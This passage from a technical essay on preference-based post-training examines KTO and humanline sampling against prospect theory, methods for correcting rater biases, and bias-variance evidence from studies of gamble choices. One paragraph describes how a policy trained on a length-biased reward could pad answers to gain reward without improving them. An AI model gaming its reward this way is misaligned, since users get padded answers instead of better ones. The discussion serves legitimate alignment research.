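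A problem of a different kind affects humanline sampling, the two-sided version of the test. Write $\rho$ for a token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. In the human case, both random thresholds follow a Beta distribution with parameters $\gamma$ and 1, and the chance that such a variable falls below a number $b$ between 0 and 1 is $b^\gamma$. A token has to pass both tests, so its chance of surviving is

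$$\left(\frac{\rho}{M_P}\right)^{\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\rho\,M_R}\right)^{\gamma} = \frac{1}{(M_P M_R)^{\gamma}}$$

When the human constant is the same on both sides, the ratio cancels and humanline sampling drops tokens at random. For example, if both upper limits are 4 and $\gamma$ is 0.61, every token has an 18 percent chance of surviving, whether the policy has made it four times as likely or a quarter as likely. Sampling becomes selective only if the constants on the two sides differ, or if the second parameter of a Beta distribution moves away from 1, its value under prospect theory.

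Clipping departs furthest from the human case. To turn the random thresholds into fixed ones, Liu and colleagues let both parameters of each Beta distribution grow without limit. In the human case, one parameter is fixed at 1 and the other is at most 1. At the median $\gamma$, the human variable has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.30. In the clipping limit, the standard deviation is zero, which no human value of $\gamma$ produces.

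The same limit would also produce a clipping range of 0.9 to 50, or almost any other. The theorem that PPO's clipping is a special case of humanline sampling is correct, but it depends on defining humanline sampling broadly enough to include methods well beyond models of human perception. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that clipping resembles human perception.

The experiments offer another check, because developers also use $p^\gamma$ to control randomness in text generation. They set a temperature $T$, which raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. An exponent of 0.61 corresponds to a temperature of about 1.6. At that temperature, if there were only two possible tokens, one with a probability of 10 percent would be chosen 21 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues generated their online samples at a temperature of 0.7, at which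 the same token would be chosen 4 percent of the time. For instruction following, they also excluded the least likely tokens, which had a combined probability of about 5 percent.

Chicago Booth reports evidence that online training distorts probabilities just as people do, but the online data that served as the standard of success in these runs made rare outputs rarer, which is the opposite of the human distortion. Liu and colleagues' argument doesn't strictly require human distortion in the samples, only that online samples lie closer to perception than offline ones. Still, if the derivation described something important, raising the temperature would be the easiest way to exploit it. Long answers sampled token by token at a temperature of 1.6 might well be incoherent, which would be a reason to doubt that $p^\gamma$ describes how people perceive text.

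### Copying and clipping tested separately

Liu and colleagues also removed the two parts of humanline one at a time. Most of the improvement came from syncing, their name for regularly copying the policy into the reference model. Without it, performance was as bad as in plain offline training. Syncing alone fell short of online training, and adding early clipping closed the rest of the gap.

The larger share of the gain comes from syncing, which has a less specific psychological basis than clipping. Liu and colleagues derive clipping from the theory's weighting function, but they base syncing on a looser analogy with people's changing expectations.

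The exact clipping range made little difference. Five settings for humanline DPO, with lower limits between 0.14 and 0.37 and upper limits between 4.5 and 20, gave length-controlled win rates from 22.6 to 24.8, with standard errors of about 1.3.

There are at least two ordinary reasons why syncing might help. One concerns the strength of the tie to the starting model. The best policy under the usual objective is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$. If training reached that policy, copied it into the reference model and started again, then after $n$ rounds the result would be

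$$\pi_n(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{n}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original reference model. Ten rounds at a $\beta$ of 0.1 have the same effect as one round at 0.01. Real training moves on long before it reaches the best policy, so the effect is weaker, but it goes in the same direction. Liu and colleagues kept $\beta$ the same with and without humanline to make the comparison fair. As a result, the plain offline runs stayed more tightly bound to the starting model, and an offline run with a lower $\beta$ might have recovered part of the gain.

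The other reason is that frequent copying keeps a pair's weight in the update from shrinking much. With a fixed reference model and $\beta$ at 0.1, a DPO pair starts with a weight of 0.050, which drops to 0.012 once training has raised its margin to 20. If the reference model is only one update behind, the margin might be 2, and the weight is still 0.045. All pairs then keep almost equal weight. Copying at every step also makes the shape of the value function nearly irrelevant, because the log-ratios stay in a narrow region where the curve is almost straight. The two parts of the human account, a curved value function and a fast-moving reference point, therefore partly cancel each other.

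Copying the policy into the reference model may also account for some of the online advantage that humanline was designed to match. Liu and colleagues' online DPO and KTO runs replaced the reference model with the latest policy at the start of every 32-step round, while the plain offline runs kept it fixed. A run with fresh data and a fixed reference model would show how much of the advantage came from the data and how much from updating the reference model.

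Liu and colleagues say that the way the policy is copied into the reference model also matters. Humanline syncing copies it before the update. Gorbatovski and colleagues had already proposed copying it after the update, in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024). When Liu and colleagues tried copying afterward on offline data, it did much worse than humanline syncing. They copied every 1,024 steps, the best interval they could find for that method, but at every step for humanline. Their tests with humanline GRPO show that performance declines steadily once the interval exceeds four steps. The comparison therefore changes both the order and the frequency of copying, so it can't show that the order matters.

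The 1,024-step interval is also puzzling. One pass over 10,000 pairs in batches of 32 takes about 313 steps, so unless this run was much longer than the others, it would have ended before the reference model was first refreshed. Perhaps the 1,024 refers to examples, which would make the interval 32 steps, the same as in online DPO. Then the poor result would suggest that refreshing the reference model that often isn't enough by itself to produce the online advantage.

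### The case for the human account

Liu and colleagues describe their theory as complementary to the explanations based on coverage, generation and simpler search. This is reasonable, since fresh samples could both improve coverage and lie closer to what people perceive. But to add something, their theory should predict results that the others don't.

The best argument for this explanation is that it led to a method that worked. Liu and colleagues started from the idea that the source of the data is incidental, used it to design a change to the loss, and improved three quite different losses with the same clipping range. None of the rival explanations had led anyone to that combination. A theory that leads researchers to useful experiments has some value even if its premises are wrong.

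However, a method can succeed for reasons other than those that inspired it, and researchers had already tried most of the ingredients without appealing to perception. Liu and colleagues also say that their theory leads to their rule for choosing offline data, which is to prefer answers to which the starting model gives a high average log-probability. Tang and colleagues had already found that offline training improves when the data come from a distribution close to the starting policy, and explained that training on such data imitates the early stage of online training.

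Ethayarajh and colleagues chose the name "human-aware" by analogy with hardware-aware methods, which engineers design around the limits of a chip. They say the name doesn't mean that a simple loss is fully aware of human behaviour. On this more modest reading, prospect theory is a source of designs, and experiments can support those designs without settling the psychological questions. The KTO paper's stronger claim, that these losses work partly because they reflect human biases, needs a different kind of evidence.

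### A control with non-human distortions

The missing experiment would compare human distortions with equally strong distortions of a different shape. The tests so far mostly compare a human-like loss with one that lacks the feature, or with one that has no sensible limit. An improvement over such a baseline shows that some distortion helps, but not that the distortion has to be human.

To reverse the weighting function, researchers could replace the exponent of 0.61 with its reciprocal, 1.64, which makes rare outputs seem rarer to a similar degree. They could generate online data at temperatures of 1.64, 1 and 0.61 and train otherwise identical models on them. The existing runs at a temperature of 0.7 are close to the reversed condition, 0.61. For the value function, they could double the slope below the reference point in one model and above it in another, keeping the average size of the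 updates equal. KTO's table of weights is a rough version of this comparison, in which human-like loss aversion did worse on reasoning but better on mathematics.

Clipping needs several controls. One could drop the same share of tokens at random, another could use limits that are uneven in the opposite direction but affect the same number of tokens, and a third could replace early clipping with a tighter cap on the whole update. All should use the same copying schedule, but each needs its own search for a good learning rate and gradient cap, since Liu and colleagues had to readjust those settings for humanline. The comparison should also include plain offline training with a lower $\beta$.

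The differences could be small. Given the standard errors in the instruction-following tests, a gap of less than 4 points between two runs could easily be due to chance. Each version would therefore need several runs, which is affordable for offline training of an 8-billion-parameter model.

If the reversed distortions worked equally well, the human shape would be irrelevant and the benefit would come from controlling the updates. If the human versions worked better, the next step would be to vary their strength. The best strength should stay near the values measured in people if it reflects human perception, but shift with model size, label noise and the age of the data if it depends on optimization. KTO's best $\beta$ and humanline's best copying interval have already varied between experiments.

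## Correcting for human biases instead of copying them

KTO and humanline put a description of human distortions into the loss. A developer can also use that description to correct for the distortions, by putting it into the feedback model, which links people's preferences to their judgments. A developer who knows how raters misjudge answers can work back from a judgment to what the rater wanted, just as someone who knows that a kitchen scale reads 50 grams heavy can subtract 50 grams.

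### One rater and a rare error

Suppose a model can answer tax questions in a direct or a cautious style. A direct answer is worth 3 points to the user, but 5 percent of direct answers contain an error that subtracts 20 points. A cautious answer contains less information but is never wrong, and it is worth 1 point. The direct style is worth 3 − 0.05 × 20 = 2 points on average, 1 point more than the cautious style.

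The rater knows the error rate but overweights it. With Tversky and Kahneman's median constant for losses, a 5 percent chance gets a weight of about 11 percent. If nothing else is distorted, the direct style feels worth 3 − 0.11 × 20 = 0.8 points, so the cautious style seems better by 0.2 points.

A loss with the same distortion assigns the direct style a value of 0.8 and trains the model to be cautious. If the rater's labels already contain the overweighting and the loss applies the same curve again, the 5 percent chance counts as 18 percent and the value of the direct style falls to −0.6. KTO and humanline apply their curves to log-ratios, not to the chance of a factual error, so they don't literally double the distortion, but they don't remove the overweighting from the labels either.

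A feedback model that discounts the distortion treats the cost of an error as an unknown, $c$. Suppose the rater's choices show a gap of −0.2 between the direct and the cautious style. Then

$$3 - 0.11\,c - 1 = -0.2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c = 20$$

The developer recalculates the gap with the true error rate, gets +1 and trains the model to be direct. A developer who wrongly assumes that the rater perceives probabilities accurately would use 0.05 instead of 0.11 and get an error penalty of 44. The trained model would then treat errors as more than twice as bad as this person thinks, perhaps on other subjects too.

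### What the rationality parameter does

To read a gap off someone's choices, a developer has to assume how often people pick the option they value less. The standard assumption is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of choosing an option rises exponentially with its reward:

$$\Pr(\text{choose } y) = \frac{e^{\eta\, r(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\eta\, r(y')}}$$

The rationality parameter $\eta$ sets how consistently people choose the better option. Researchers usually write it as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to the $\beta$ of the KL penalty. With two options, the formula becomes $\sigma(\eta\Delta)$, and the Bradley-Terry model is the case where $\eta$ is 1.

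| $\eta$ | Choice of the better option, gap of 1 | Choice of the better option, gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 55% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 73% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 98% |

With $\eta$ at 1, the rater in the example picks the direct answer 45 percent of the time. Without the distortion, the rater would pick it 73 percent of the time. Changing $\eta$ can't explain a rate below half, because under any positive value an undistorted rater picks the better option more than half the time. Boltzmann rationality describes random mistakes, whereas a bias pushes judgments in one direction. A developer who fits this model to the rater's choices will conclude that the cautious style is better, no matter how many choices they collect.

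The predictions depend only on the product of $\eta$ and the reward gap. If every judgment has the same $\eta$, halving it and doubling all the rewards leaves the predictions unchanged.

### Biased choices can carry more information

In simulations, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021, *Human irrationality*) found that biased people can be easier to learn from than perfectly rational ones, though they had expected the opposite. They simulated people acting in 20 small, random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward settings, and had an algorithm infer each person's rewards from the actions, which is known as inverse reinforcement learning. They created eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness and optimism, by changing one part of the planning at a time. When the algorithm had the correct model of the bias, seven of the eight kinds allowed better inference than perfect rationality,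 at some strength of the bias and with enough data.

This happens because a perfectly rational person who prefers A to B always picks A, whether A is better by 1 point or by 3. Their choices show which option they prefer, but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\eta = 1$ picks A 73 percent of the time in the first case and 95 percent in the second, so we can infer how strong the preference is from how often they mistakenly pick B.

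Chan and colleagues found a similar effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way under all four, and the algorithm gave the true reward a typical probability of about 25 percent, no better than a guess. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the reward gave enough weight to speed. This difference in behavior raised the typical probability of the true reward to about 50 percent.

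In the random problems, only the bias modelled on prospect theory's value function never made a person's behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did. This bias flattened large rewards and weighed losses more or less heavily than gains. But a bias that distorted probabilities, the other half of prospect theory, was among the most informative. It raised each probability to a power and rescaled the results, much like the $p^\gamma$ that Liu and colleagues use. It was most informative with an exponent of 0.1, which makes unlikely outcomes seem almost as likely as likely ones.

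These benefits depend on a correct feedback model. When the algorithm treated systematic biases as Boltzmann noise, it did far worse, sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its starting guess. For example, if a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they never notice a larger one further away, the algorithm infers that the larger reward isn't much better.

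In many cases, Chan and colleagues got better results by assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength than by assuming noise. A rough estimate is also enough in the tax example. If the developer thinks that 5 percent feels like 8 percent, the estimated harm from an error is 27.5 and the corrected gap is +0.6, which still favours the direct style. Any assumed weight above 5.5 percent gives the right ranking.

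All these people were simulated, and the algorithm learned from their actions instead of from their comparisons of texts. The results show how a good model of bias could help, but not how to find one for real raters.

### The same behaviour fits many preferences

A rater who gives a 5 percent chance a weight of 11 percent and puts the harm from an error at 20 makes the same choice between the two styles as one who perceives the chance accurately and puts the harm at 44. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They prove that the same ambiguity arises for all behaviour, because some planner can produce any given behaviour from any given reward function.

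Some of these explanations are absurd. The rater might have no preferences and just act this way, or might want only to make these choices. The rater might even want the opposite of what they choose and fail every time. Scientists usually dismiss absurd explanations because simpler ones are available, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that these are close to the simplest possible, since they need little beyond a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation has to include more, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is still a conjecture. But the proof about the absurd ones already assumes complete knowledge of the person's behaviour, so more data of the same kind won't help.

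Length shows what this means for post-training. Suppose raters respond to the quality of two answers and also to the difference in length, $\Delta L$:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\text{pick first})}{\Pr(\text{pick second})} = \eta\,\Delta r + b\,\Delta L$$

If the developer adds $cL$ to the reward, where $c$ is now any constant, and subtracts $\eta c$ from $b$, every prediction stays the same. The developer therefore can't tell from comparisons alone whether people value long answers or are merely impressed by them.

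An additional assumption can solve this problem, for example that a person has the same bias in similar tasks. Suppose the error rate of the direct style rises to 10 percent. The rater with the distortion weights this as 17 percent and picks the direct answer 20 percent of the time. The accurate rater, who assigns an error a penalty of 44, picks it only 8 percent of the time. The developer can then tell the two raters apart, provided that neither the weighting curve nor the penalty changes with the error rate.

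Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, used this assumption to learn biases from data. They simulated people with various biases moving around grids with good and bad squares, and trained a neural network to imitate how these people planned. One of their two methods also needed tasks with known rewards, which supplied 7,000 of its 8,000 demonstrations. The other assumed that people plan almost optimally. The scores are percentages of the highest possible reward, averaged over 12 kinds of simulated people.

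| Assumption about the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plans optimally | 67.0 |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7 |
| Planning learned, with some rewards known | 89.5 |
| Planning learned, starting from near-optimal | about 86 |
| Planning learned, with neither aid | about 0 |

The last row is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since learning the bias with no further assumption gave useless results. When the simulated person planned optimally, the more flexible learned models scored about 87, while an exact planning model scored 98.1. But the exact model scored only 8.7 when the person's choices were noisy. Shah and colleagues conclude that, at least for now, developers need something between a fixed account of human bias and a purely learned one.

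A developer can also use an upper limit on the size of the bias, without knowing what the bias is. In the tax example, the distortion shifts the gap by 1.2 points, so it can only reverse comparisons whose true gap is smaller than that. If no bias shifts a gap by more than 1.2 points, any apparent gap larger than that has the right sign.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't regard the problem as hopeless. People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Developers would have to build in some of these assumptions.

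### From biased labels to a biased model

If raters prefer answers that are long, agree with them or use familiar phrases, the reward model can learn to score such answers higher, and the policy can then learn to produce them. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate corrects for length bias, though in an automatic judge's verdicts rather than in training labels.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) traced biases from the labels to the model in a controlled setting, using questions designed to elicit known biases. In the best-known question, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

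For each question, the researchers paired an unbiased answer with a biased one and marked the biased one as preferred in three out of four labels. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The model picked the unbiased answer 42.4 percent of the time before this training and less than 2 percent of the time afterwards. Biased answers became more common than biased labels because the reward model scores the biased answer higher when most labels prefer it, and a policy that maximizes the score will give that answer nearly every time. The labels were simulated, so the experiment can't show how biased real raters are.

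Nishimori and colleagues' symmetric losses wouldn't have helped, because they work despite wrong labels only when most labels are right. With 75 percent of the labels wrong, training on such a loss would also favour the biased answers.

The model's starting score of 42.4 percent was below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two options. It had received no preference training, so some bias probably came from pretraining, though some answers may have failed to name an option at all. Horter and colleagues cite earlier work, including that of Malberg and colleagues, for biases that come from pretraining. For biases that come from later training, they cite Itzhak and colleagues' *Instructed to Bias* (2024) and a 2025 paper by Cheung and colleagues, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Correcting the feedback model directly addresses only the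 biases that enter through the labels.

Bias in the loss is also different from bias in the model's behaviour. Horter and colleagues' baseline used an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, with no human distortion in it, and still produced a heavily biased model. Conversely, a model trained on sound financial advice with a loss-averse loss could still give sound financial advice, because the loss aversion affects how strongly each example counts, not what it recommends. The KTO and humanline experiments measured the quality and accuracy of answers, so they don't show whether those losses make a model's own reasoning more biased.

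### Discounting suspect judgments

Horter and colleagues correct the labels by giving each one its own rationality parameter. A second language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability $D_i$ that the preferred answer in comparison $i$ reflects a cognitive bias. The comparison then gets

$$\eta_i = \sigma\big(k\,(\theta - D_i)\big)$$

On the larger of the two datasets, $k$ was 30 and the threshold $\theta$ was 0.4. A comparison with a $D_i$ of 0.3 therefore gets an $\eta_i$ of 0.95, and one with a $D_i$ of 0.5 gets 0.05. The reward model trains on all the comparisons, but the suspect ones barely affect it.

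With three biased labels for each unbiased one, the unbiased answer gets the higher reward only if its single label outweighs the other three combined. A fixed $\eta$ can't achieve this. Horter and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1 and a random value for each question, and all failed. On the smaller dataset, they also tried lowering $\eta$ for whole questions that seemed likely to provoke bias. This failed too, because the biased and unbiased labels on a question still had the same weight.

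| Biased labels for each unbiased label | Unbiased answers with fixed $\eta$ | Unbiased answers with varying $\eta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

In every row, the corrected model scored above the untrained model's 42.4 percent, so good feedback can apparently also undo some of the bias from pretraining. A Qwen model improved from 45.8 to 60.0 percent. The training had no significant effect on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions and the only check of general ability.

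Most of the improvement seems to come from the judge, however. Each question had one sound answer and one biased answer, so a judge that can identify the biased answer has practically solved the question. After the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge's systematic mistakes, it identified the biased answer in 82.2 percent of pairs on the larger dataset. For the 21 biases that the judge identified at least 85 percent of the time, the trained model improved by more than 80 points over the baseline. For the four on which the judge's accuracy was close to chance, the model improved by no more than 1 point. Training a model on the judge's choices alone would show whether the simulated raters contributed anything. The method would be more valuable where human raters have knowledge that the judge lacks, but these datasets can't test that.

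### Training first and adjusting afterwards

Developers can also keep a distortion out of training and apply it later. The best evidence for this comes from image classifiers, not language models, and concerns errors that people have good reason to weigh unequally. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studied networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, where missing a case is much worse than a false alarm. Developers usually build this difference into the loss, for instance by giving pneumonia 99 times the weight of other classes. The paper compared this with training on an unweighted loss and adjusting the predictions afterwards to reflect the difference.

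For a choice between two classes, the conversion is simple. If the true probability of pneumonia is $q$ and its weight is $w$, the prediction that minimizes the weighted loss is

$$\frac{w\,q}{w\,q + 1 - q}$$

With a weight of 99, a 10 percent probability becomes a prediction of 92 percent, and a 50 percent probability becomes 99 percent. These patients are very different, but their weighted predictions are nearly the same, so learning to distinguish them barely reduces a network's weighted loss. An unweighted loss rewards the network for learning the difference, and the weights can be applied later with the formula.

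Training without weights and converting the predictions afterwards gave an average weighted loss of 0.749, compared with 0.805 for the network trained to minimize that loss. All five unweighted runs beat the best weighted one. The same approach did better on average in all seven comparisons, which included everyday photographs, with improvements of 1.4 to 27 percent. The benefit for the final classifications was smaller, and there was none for two of the lung and heart conditions. Without the conversion, the unweighted predictions did worse than those from weighted training.

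*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives conditions under which training without preferences is at least as good as training with them for every later decision. The main idea is that information lost in training can't be recovered afterwards. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 10 percent chance of an illness and half have a 40 percent chance. Missing a case counts as a loss of 4 and treating a healthy person as a loss of 1, so treatment is worthwhile above 20 percent. A doctor who can tell the groups apart treats only the second, for an average loss of 0.5 per patient. If training has merged the groups into one with a 25 percent chance of illness, the doctor treats everyone and the average loss rises to 0.75.

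The theorem requires that building in preferences makes additional information less valuable to the learner. Whether this holds for weighted log loss depends on how the weights are scaled, and Gans warns that it may not hold under some common scalings. The theorem also assumes that people can turn probabilities into good decisions. When that takes too much effort, building their preferences into the system can be better.

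Gans extends the argument to language models trained on human feedback. Such training helps if the objective is stable and matches what people want. If objectives vary or are uncertain, a model trained on one fixed weighting of them becomes less useful for other weightings. If the learned reward is wrong, training can amplify the error. This part of the argument is theoretical.

KTO's multipliers resemble the weights in the X-ray experiment, so the same argument suggests leaving them equal and applying loss aversion later. A developer who trains a separate reward model can do this by fitting it to unweighted judgments, then giving bad outcomes more weight when choosing among answers, with a different weight for each use. DPO and KTO train the policy directly, so they have no such intermediate step. KTO's best reasoning scores came with equal multipliers, which fits this view, but they come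 from one model and have other possible explanations. It is also unclear how far results for classifiers carry over, because a classifier outputs a probability that a formula can convert, while a language model outputs text.

### Perceived and considered value

The case for copying human biases starts from the fact that people's biases affect how useful they find a model. Someone who dreads tax errors may worry about every direct answer, including the 95 percent that are right, and the calculation that favoured the direct style by 1 point did not count this worry. Ethayarajh and colleagues' theorem supports this argument by showing that a method can fit people's choices perfectly without maximizing the value they feel. Correction also requires somebody to decide which judgments are mistakes. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when a language model overrides what people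 say they prefer. They respond that they override preferences only where long-running psychological experiments have shown people to be less rational.

A small bias is much safer in a person choosing between two answers than in a reward that a model is trained to maximize. If a bias shifts the apparent gap between two answers by at most 0.1 points, it can only make the person choose an answer that is worse by less than 0.1 points. Training, however, searches for new answers that increase the reward. Suppose raters overvalue every extra 100 words by 0.1 points, and the reward copies this bias. It hardly matters between two answers of similar length, but a policy can add 1,000 words and gain a full point of reward without improving the answer. A KL penalty limits this but doesn't remove the incentive.

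The alternative is to aim for considered value, which is what people would endorse if they had the facts and time to think. This is the better target for questions with a right answer. Few people who understand the Linda problem would want a model that repeats their mistake. Horter and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people sometimes preferred machines to follow the intention behind an instruction rather than its literal wording.

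The tax example is harder. The participants in Tversky and Kahneman's study knew the odds of every gamble and still gave them distorted weights, so information alone may not change the rater's mind. Reflection may not settle the matter either. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a 1974 study of the Allais paradox, a set of choices where people disagree about what is rational. Some participants changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. Even the order of questions can affect what people say about their own values, so what counts as a considered value depends partly on who asks and how.

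For matters of taste and worry, then, there is a strong case for going by perceived value, and the developer doesn't always need to choose for the user. A model could give the direct answer, say that such answers are wrong about one time in twenty, and also offer the cautious version. By Gans's argument, this works only for users who can use that error rate well.

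## Assuming less about people and learning more from data

Copying human biases and correcting for them both require a developer to describe those biases in advance. Other researchers prefer to assume very little about people and let a flexible model learn from many judgments. They accept that a good assumption reduces the data needed at first, but object that no simple account of people is exactly right and that collecting more judgments does not reduce its error.

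### Misfit and noise

Statisticians call this the bias-variance trade-off. Suppose a developer wants to predict $f(x)$, the average rating that people would give to an output $x$. Each of $n$ observed ratings equals $f(x)$ plus random noise with a variance of $\sigma^2$. The developer fits a model with $p$ adjustable numbers, or parameters, by minimizing squared error. Even with unlimited data, the best version of the model, $f_M$, may differ from $f$. With limited data, the fitted version $\hat f$ also differs from $f_M$, because the fit follows some of the noise:

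$$f - \hat f = (f - f_M) + (f_M - \hat f)$$

The noise averages out to zero, so the two parts neither reinforce nor cancel each other on average, and their squares add up. The average square of the first part is the squared misfit, $b^2$. To find the second, take a model that sorts outputs into $p$ groups of equal size and predicts each group's average rating. Each average comes from $n/p$ ratings, so its variance is $\sigma^2 p/n$. Other linear models give the same result on the outputs they were fitted to:

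$$\text{expected squared error} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 p}{n}$$

In one example, a restricted model has 2 parameters and a squared misfit of 0.01, while a flexible model has 200 parameters and no misfit. The noise has a variance of 1.

| Number of ratings | Error of the restricted model | Error of the flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0120 | 0.2000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0102 | 0.0200 |
| 19,800 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
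| 100,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0002 |

The lines cross at 19,800 ratings, where $0.01 + 2/n = 200/n$. In general, the crossover is $\sigma^2$ times the difference in the number of parameters, divided by the squared misfit. Doubling the noise variance doubles the crossover to 39,600 ratings. Halving the misfit quadruples it to 79,200, so an assumption that is nearly right can stay worthwhile for any data set the developer can afford.

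The toy model leaves out a lot. Neural networks with far more parameters than data points sometimes predict new cases well, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how much noise they pick up. Developers can also enlarge a model as data arrive, instead of choosing its size once. The formula assumes that future ratings come from the same people as past ones, and that raters make only random errors. A systematic error, such as preferring long answers, is part of $f$, and the flexible model will learn to reproduce it.

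A human-aware loss also differs from a model with too few parameters, because the policy is the same large network whichever loss trains it. But the loss can still train that network toward the wrong target. For example, a developer may want narrow majorities to count for less, but KTO with equal multipliers trains the policy to always produce the output the majority prefers, no matter how many votes are collected.

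### Predicting choices between gambles

Research on gambling choices can test the trade-off fairly directly, because psychologists have detailed theories of how people choose and can compare the theories' predictions with what people did. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) started from a psychological model called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools). BEAST compares two gambles by their expected values, then adds the results of some imagined draws and a random error. The draws represent tendencies such as expecting the worst outcome or treating all outcomes as equally likely.

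The researchers used BEAST to predict choices in about 100,000 invented problems and trained a small neural network to reproduce those predictions. They then trained the network a little further on real choices. They first tested it on laboratory data from a 2015 competition with 150 problems. They measured error as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people who chose a gamble.

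| Method | Error on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Neural network, real choices only | 0.0739 |
| Best other learning method, real choices only | 0.0552 |
| BEAST alone | 0.0099 |
| Competition winner | 0.0088 |
| Neural network trained on BEAST, then on real choices | 0.0053 |

The network without BEAST was typically off by about 27 percentage points, and the network with it by about 7. With so few problems to learn from, a flexible model with no built-in assumptions about people was almost useless.

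Bourgin and colleagues then collected a much larger data set, choices13k, with 242,879 judgments on 13,006 problems. About 16 Amazon Mechanical Turk participants responded to each problem. The researchers set aside a fifth of the problems for testing and trained networks on growing shares of the rest. With the smallest share, about 100 problems, the network that had first learned from BEAST had an error of 0.016, compared with 0.039 for one that started from random weights. The advantage shrank to 0.0009 with a quarter of the training data and 0.0003 with half. With all of it, the two errors were almost the same, at 0.00945 and 0.00947 respectively.

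So the assumption reduced the data needed early on, as the toy model predicts, but it didn't limit performance later. BEAST supplied only the network's starting point, and training on enough real choices could move the network away from it.

*Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, 2021) tested theories that do restrict the result. The study used 9,831 problems, about 9,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, and built each theory's constraints into a neural network. The expected utility network could learn any smooth utility curve but could not distort the probabilities. The prospect theory network could also learn a curve for weighting probabilities. The least constrained network could use all the information about both gambles in any way.

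| Model | Problems in which it predicted the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with a learned curve | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory with learned curves | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.8% |

Theories with formulas that researchers had written by hand did better than learned versions on small data sets, comparable to those in earlier experiments, but the learned versions overtook them as data increased. A learned utility curve beat every hand-written one with only a quarter of the data. The 1992 cumulative version of prospect theory beat the simpler version on small data sets but fell slightly behind on large ones. BEAST, the best model on small data sets, also ended up behind the unconstrained network.

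Sceptics of strong assumptions expect this crossover, though the assumptions don't limit accuracy very much. Prospect theory with well-fitted curves predicted the majority's choice only 2.5 percentage points less often than a network with no built-in theory. A developer with little data could reasonably accept that loss.

The unconstrained network did better mainly because people's view of one gamble depends on the alternative. Peterson and colleagues captured most of this with their mixture of theories, which blends two value curves and two weighting curves according to the pair of gambles. One value curve came out loss averse and the other symmetric. One weighting curve exaggerates small probabilities and the other is a straight line. The mixture matched the unconstrained network with less data, so the right assumptions were still useful even with data from 9,000 problems.

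The same population can look loss averse in one choice and not in another. This is a problem for post-training methods such as KTO, which applies one value curve to every prompt, and humanline, which applies one clipping range. The single weighting curve that Peterson and colleagues learned also exaggerated small probabilities much less than prospect theory's usual curve does, which they attribute partly to their wider range of problems. The median constant from 1992 might be too strong even for gambles.

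### Abundant data from different people

A larger data set helps only if it represents the people the developer cares about. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the online choices and tested them on the laboratory choices, and vice versa. A network that started from BEAST and was then trained on the laboratory data had an error of 0.0053 on unseen laboratory problems and 0.0277 on online ones.

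The difference was clearest when one gamble was plainly better than the other, because the online participants' choices were then closer to an even split. Thomas and colleagues suspected that some of them were guessing, so they added a share of guessers and some further random noise to the laboratory network. Its error on the online problems fell to 0.0153. This also casts some doubt on the mixture of theories, which has a special rule for plainly inferior gambles and may owe part of its success to inattentive participants.

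Starting from BEAST also helped the networks in the other direction. For a network of Bourgin and colleagues' design trained on the online choices, it reduced the error on unseen laboratory problems from 0.0194 to 0.0138. On the online problems, it reduced the error from 0.0130 to 0.0100, a larger benefit than Bourgin and colleagues had found with the full data set. However, BEAST's developers fitted it to laboratory choices, so starting from it may have given the network some indirect information about the laboratory participants.

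Paid raters and ordinary users may differ in the same way. If contractors rush through comparisons, a flexible preference model learns the effects of rushing along with their preferences, and collecting ten times as many rushed comparisons reduces the model's uncertainty about both.

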